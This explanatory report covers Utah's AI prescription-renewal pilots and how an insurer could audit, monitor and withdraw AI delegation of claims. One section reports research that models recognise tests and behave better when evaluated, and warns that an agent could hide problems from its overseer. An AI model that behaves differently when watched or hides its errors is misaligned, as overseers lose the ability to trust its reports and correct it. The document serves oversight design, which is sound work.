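The Office considered three options. The strictest would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The Office rejected this because it would exclude too many of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office also noted that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills without seeing a full record. It recommended a middle option over leaving the rules unchanged. Doctronic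 would encourage patients to share their records or book an appointment, and ask those who decline why.

One of the Office's arguments is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests, so a full record would add little. Its examples weaken this argument. It cites a kidney function test as relevant to the diabetes drug metformin, which is on the list. It also proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. The physicians' requests for laboratory results in the first five months also weaken the argument.

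The Office was stricter about particular drugs after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and the request would go to a physician if any answer was worrying. These patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. According to the later slides, one drug came off the list and the state tightened the rules on medical records.

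These changes came from clinicians who knew which drugs were dangerous. An overall agreement rate would probably not have led to the changes, because requests for a drug such as flecainide, like the insurer's house fires, may be too rare to affect that rate much.

### Who answers for a mistake?

A physician who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but in the pilot's third phase, the physician named on a renewal may never have seen the request. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber, or the company for authorising renewals without a licence. The division waived only its own enforcement, and the agreement preserves the right of anyone harmed by the system to sue.

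Doctronic's terms of service, however, seemed to limit that right. The Office found in its memorandum that the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and to stop applying the other two provisions to renewals. The slides' list of changes to the pilot includes updated terms to clarify liability.

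According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, criticised the contract in JAMA Health Forum for being unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said the courts had not yet worked out whether a company in this position bears the responsibility a physician normally would, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy for its AI system. The policy could help pay an injured patient, but it doesn't settle whether the company is liable.

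Patients could still sue under the agreement, but it did not make clear who would have to pay. That is a serious gap in a plan to remove a physician's approval, and a higher rate of agreement with physicians would not have closed it.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

In August 2026, seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in its first phase, in which a physician approved every renewal. The results so far therefore come from renewals that the AI drafted and a physician reviewed before they were issued, although news reports often describe the system as autonomous. Utah's agreement with Doctronic ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months.

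Meanwhile, the state approved three more pilots. In the first, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla Health's system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne to patients who may never have used them. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the system issues them. For the next 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions daily, after they are issued. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. August AI plans to authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercise programmes. Neither had started by early October. All three pilots could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

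Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. A rate of 96% would fail Legion's test, but Nolla's system has to choose a treatment instead of just continuing one, which gives clinicians more ways to disagree. The 100 patients in its first phase also provide less evidence than Doctronic's 250. Even with no disagreements, 100 cases would rule out only disagreement rates above about 3%. A smaller test is easier to defend for acne creams than for blood thinners. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the pilot excludes severe acne and drugs taken by mouth.

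Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI system after its adoption, with less scrutiny than the system faced at first. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs to Doctronic's list once the system has proved safe. The new pilots differ somewhat from scope creep because each company needs its own agreement and period of prior review. But Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions before its first renewal pilot had reported any results from renewals made without prior review. In its slides, the state also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

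The agreements may also differ in how well they protect patients. Doctronic's preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed by its system, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), refers only to people who are "physically harmed". The Nolla wording might be less helpful to a patient whose loss was purely financial.

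Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device, in which case it could need the FDA's permission. So far the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In October the state also announced partnerships with third-party evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health are among the organisations that signed contracts to test AI tools and report back.

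On 24 November the Office published a draft law that would replace some of these case-by-case arrangements with general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft would treat the company behind a clinical AI system as a provider and give it no protection from malpractice claims. The draft also defines "meaningful review", which requires a licensed clinician to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's first phase might meet that definition if its physicians read each request carefully enough, but its second phase could not, because the physician looks only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. The Office describes the draft as "not set in stone" and intends it for the legislature's 2027 session.

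## What keeps delegation justified after prior review ends?

Both of Utah's renewal agreements require monthly audits after physicians stop reading every request. An insurer that delegates claims needs audits too, because it measured the system's agreement with reviewers for one version of the system, on one mix of claims, under one standard. Suppose the insurer has delegated its small storm and spoiled-food claims, about 1,000 a month, after a long blind review in which the system got 1% of such claims wrong.

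### Why errors can increase

A change in the mix of claims can quadruple the error rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose the system is wrong on 0.5% of ordinary claims and 10% of claims from severe storms. If severe storms produce 5% of the month's claims, the overall error rate is about 1%. If they produce 37%, the overall rate rises to about 4%.

Customers can also learn what the system accepts. After delegation, a dishonest roofer might discover that the system always pays claims under £600 that include a photograph of broken tiles, and use the same photograph for fifty customers. The earlier agreement rate couldn't have revealed this fraud, because there was little reason to study what the system accepted while handlers made the final decisions. Covidence's *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis* explains that this kind of weakness is worse in software than in people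 because human errors tend to vary, while an AI system can repeat the same misunderstanding across many records.

If the insurer rents its model, the vendor may replace it with a version that is better on average but worse on this insurer's claims. Even if the old and new versions each agree with handlers on 99% of claims, they could give different answers on up to 2%, affecting as many as 20 customers a month. The insurer can also cause this problem by rewording the system's instructions or changing how it retrieves past corrections.

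The standard can change as well. If the insurer rewrites its policy to define a storm as gusts of at least 55 miles an hour, the system may keep paying for fences that blew down at 44, as handlers taught it to. Its record of agreement then shows only that it follows the old rule.

### Does the system behave differently in a test?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that leading models could tell test scenarios from real use at rates well above chance. Some models behaved better when they recognised a test, and in some experiments, suppressing the internal signs of that recognition made bad behaviour more common. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model would deceive its developers, for example, because the scenarios often look staged.

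The risk that the system behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested is probably smaller for routine claims. During the observation stage, it reads real files as they arrive, and nothing in them marks the work as a test. But the insurer could reveal the change by telling the system to "draft a decision for a handler" before delegation and "issue the decision" afterwards. The insurer should keep the instructions and tools the same where it can. Where it can't, it can run the frozen system on 1,000 past claims with each set of instructions and compare the answers. It should also run the claims twice with one of those sets, since answers may vary a little even when the instructions don't change.

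A system that recognised this comparison as a test could still pass it. But if the system only approves or rejects claims, extra errors are more likely to come from a new mix of claims or a new model version. Recognising tests is a greater concern with agents that investigate claims over many steps and report on their own work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems. The insurer should therefore choose which claims to audit only after the system has decided them.

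### How many errors will an audit catch?

Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 4%, and handlers audit a random 5% of the month's 1,000 decisions. That is 50 claims, or five hours' work. The chance that the sample contains no errors is 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%, even though about 40 customers received a wrong decision. Finding an error isn't conclusive either, because about 40% of samples would contain at least one even at the old rate of 1%. The insurer needs a rule for how many errors should trigger an investigation:

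| Claims audited each month | Chance of finding no errors at a 4% rate | Errors that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm at a 1% rate | Chance of detecting a 4% rate that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 3 or more | 1.4% | 32% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 4 or more | 1.8% | 57% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 6 or more | 1.6% | 81% |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they see the system's decision and catch only a quarter of its errors, as handlers did in an earlier example, a 4% error rate will look like 1%. Auditors should therefore decide the claims without seeing the system's decisions.

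A control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, plots each month's error rate against the range expected by chance. Its upper limit is usually three standard deviations above the normal rate $p$, where $n$ is the number of claims audited:

$$p + 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.01 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{50}} \approx 0.052$$

With 50 audits, three errors (6%) put the rate above the limit, while two (4%) leave it below. On average, the chart takes about three months to detect a rise to 4%, by which time about 120 customers have received a wrong decision. If auditors found exactly two errors every month, the chart would never signal a problem, because each signal depends only on that month's audits.

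A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from month to month by keeping a running score, like the sequential test used before delegation. Here each error adds 45 points and each correct decision subtracts 1, but the score can't fall below zero. Two errors a month, evenly spaced, would take the score past 100 at the end of the second month. If the insurer investigates at 100 points, it will detect a rise to 4% after about two months on average and have a false alarm about once every three years, compared with once every six for the monthly chart. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

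### Which decisions should auditors read?

A random audit lets the insurer estimate the overall error rate without guessing where the errors are. A risk-weighted audit concentrates on decisions that seem more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims are for garden offices, which the policy has just begun to cover. The insurer audits 25 of these and 25 of the other 900. If the month's 30 extra errors are all on garden offices, this audit will almost certainly find at least one. But if they are all among the other 900, it will find no errors 26% of the time, twice as often as a random audit of the same size.

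To estimate the overall error rate from this audit, the insurer has to count each audited garden office claim 4 times and every other audited claim 36 times, so a single error among the others changes the estimate a lot.

Complaint-driven audits cost little and can uncover a serious mistake within days. But customers complain about refusals, not about money they shouldn't have received, so the roofer with the photograph would never complain. Complaints may also increase because of a newspaper article, even if the system hasn't changed. The insurer should investigate complaints and risky claims in addition to its 50 random audits, because doing fewer random audits would make a general rise in errors harder to detect.

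### Which changes should void earlier evidence?

Audits reveal a problem only after it has affected customers. When the insurer knows about a change in advance, it can require new evidence before the change takes effect. One model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally requires a new authorisation before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative for devices that use AI, in which the manufacturer submits a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

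The plan lists specific changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer must set the pass marks in advance. If it fails to meet them or can't follow the plan, it has deviated from the authorisation and will probably need a new one.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms and put the new version into use, provided that it still detects instability about as well as the original device, within a set margin. If the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to claim this ability, because the plan included no way to test it.

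In another example, a manufacturer's plan covers retraining software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan, and that change alone means it has to apply again. An insurer that replaced its senior panel with ordinary handlers halfway through a test would have the same problem, because the new result wouldn't be comparable with the old one.

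Comparing each new version with the original, as in the alarm example, is also worthwhile. If the insurer compared each new version only with the one before and allowed it to be one percentage point worse, five updates could make the system five points worse than the version it first authorised.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The updated software had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, never both, and checked that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

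The insurer could write a similar plan for its claims system:

| Change | What the earlier evidence still supports | What the insurer should do first |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in letters to customers | The decisions, if they stay the same | Rerun past claims and compare the decisions |
| New version of the model | The old version only | Compare both versions on recent claims, then review every decision for a month |
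| New definition of a storm | Claims that don't depend on the definition | Have handlers decide affected claims under the new rule |
| Video accepted as evidence | Claims without video | Restore prior review for claims with video |
| System also sets the amount paid | Decisions to approve or reject | Observe the amounts it proposes before using them |

When the model is updated, the insurer can save time by having a panel read only the claims on which the old and new versions differ. If they differ on 20 of 1,000 recent claims, this takes two hours. Reading only these claims again misses mistakes that both versions make, so the insurer still needs the month of full review. It should also require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available. Otherwise, it may learn of a change only from its audits.

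A change control plan covers only changes that the developer makes, not outside events such as storms or fraud. Few manufacturers have used the FDA's version so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. A later research letter, covered in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, called the low uptake a "missed opportunity". The approach is also largely untested on language models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI as of 2026. An insurer would also be approving its own plan, so it should at least assign the approval to someone outside the team that builds the system.

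### When corrections become scarce

If a system gets 1% of 1,000 claims wrong each month, careful handlers can correct about ten errors a month under prior review. After prior review ends, 50 random audits a month find an average of one error every two months. Most other corrections come from unusual claims, such as those the system passes to a handler because it is uncertain or those a customer appeals. Successful appeals only turn refusals into payments, so a system trained mainly on them would learn to pay more often.

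The system makes nearly a thousand new decisions every month, but using them to fill the gap could carry its mistakes into retraining and testing. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 20 claims a month because it doesn't allow for sheltered weather stations. The audit will correct only one of these on average. If the insurer treats the other 19 as correct examples, retraining will reinforce the mistake. If it also tests the next version against them, a version that decides all 20 claims correctly will appear to be wrong on 19.

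Covidence has a better source of test data because its customers' reviewers still work in pairs. It compares its models' output with a growing record of decisions that two reviewers made independently and then reconciled. An insurer loses most of its equivalent record when it delegates.

Blind audits can replace part of that record. Fifty audits a month produce 600 expert decisions a year, which are useful for testing, but at a 1% error rate only about six of them will be corrections. If the insurer needs more training examples, it can pay handlers to decide more of the kinds of claims that cause errors. Each record should show who made the decision and whether that person had seen the system's answer, so engineers can leave out decisions nobody reviewed.

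### Do experts lose their skill?

Delegation also takes away the practice that makes handlers good at judging claims. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to take over when it fails.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known medical evidence on deskilling. It covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible polyps and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,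 in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The two groups contained different patients, and the later group was slightly younger and included more men. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the groups may have differed in other ways and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and continued to examine patients without AI, so three months seems a short time for them to lose much skill. They may instead have been less attentive on days when the software was off.

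A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a real fall of about five points. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but showed no clear lasting gain after it was removed, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

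The evidence that experts quickly lose skill is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss in clinical practice only in the Polish study. But the doctors in both studies were still doing colonoscopies, whereas delegation can take a task away from people altogether. We can't predict from either study how well a handler would decide storm claims after a year of not deciding any. New handlers may never learn the work at all.

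Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Blind audits provide some of this practice. If five handlers share the 50 monthly audits, each spends an hour a month deciding ten claims. That may not be enough practice, so the insurer should also test the handlers on old claims that a panel has already decided, and give them more practice if their accuracy falls.

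### Who can withdraw delegation?

The person who authorises delegation should be accountable for the decisions, such as the head of claims, and not the vendor or a manager whose bonus depends on how many claims the system handles. The authorisation should specify the system version, claim types, maximum payment and audit schedule. It should also have an end date, like Utah's 12-month agreement with Doctronic, so that someone has to review the evidence again before delegation continues.

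Withdrawing delegation should be easier than granting it, because suspending the system needlessly does less harm than suspending it too late. Any auditor or duty manager should be able to suspend it at once on reasonable suspicion, but only the head of claims should be able to restore it. Automatic demotion is useful at night and at weekends, but it responds only to the measurements the insurer has chosen.

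Suspension stops new mistakes but doesn't correct old ones. If a fault has lasted three months, the insurer may have to recheck 3,000 decisions, which would take 300 hours. It can recheck fewer if it recorded which versions of the model and rules produced each decision.

The insurer also needs people who can take over from the AI system. If it keeps only enough staff for the audits, it will have five of the 100 staff hours it needs in the first month after a suspension. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan to restore a previous version of their software. Such a plan would help the insurer after a bad update, but not if the claims have changed or a new kind of fraud works on both versions.

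One solution is to keep experienced handlers on house fires and other claims that the insurer hasn't delegated, and have them take back the whole delegated queue for a week each year. This maintains their skill and shows whether the insurer can do without the system. A big storm could still bring more claims than they can handle, so the insurer should decide beforehand which claims can wait, and which small ones it would rather pay without review than delay.
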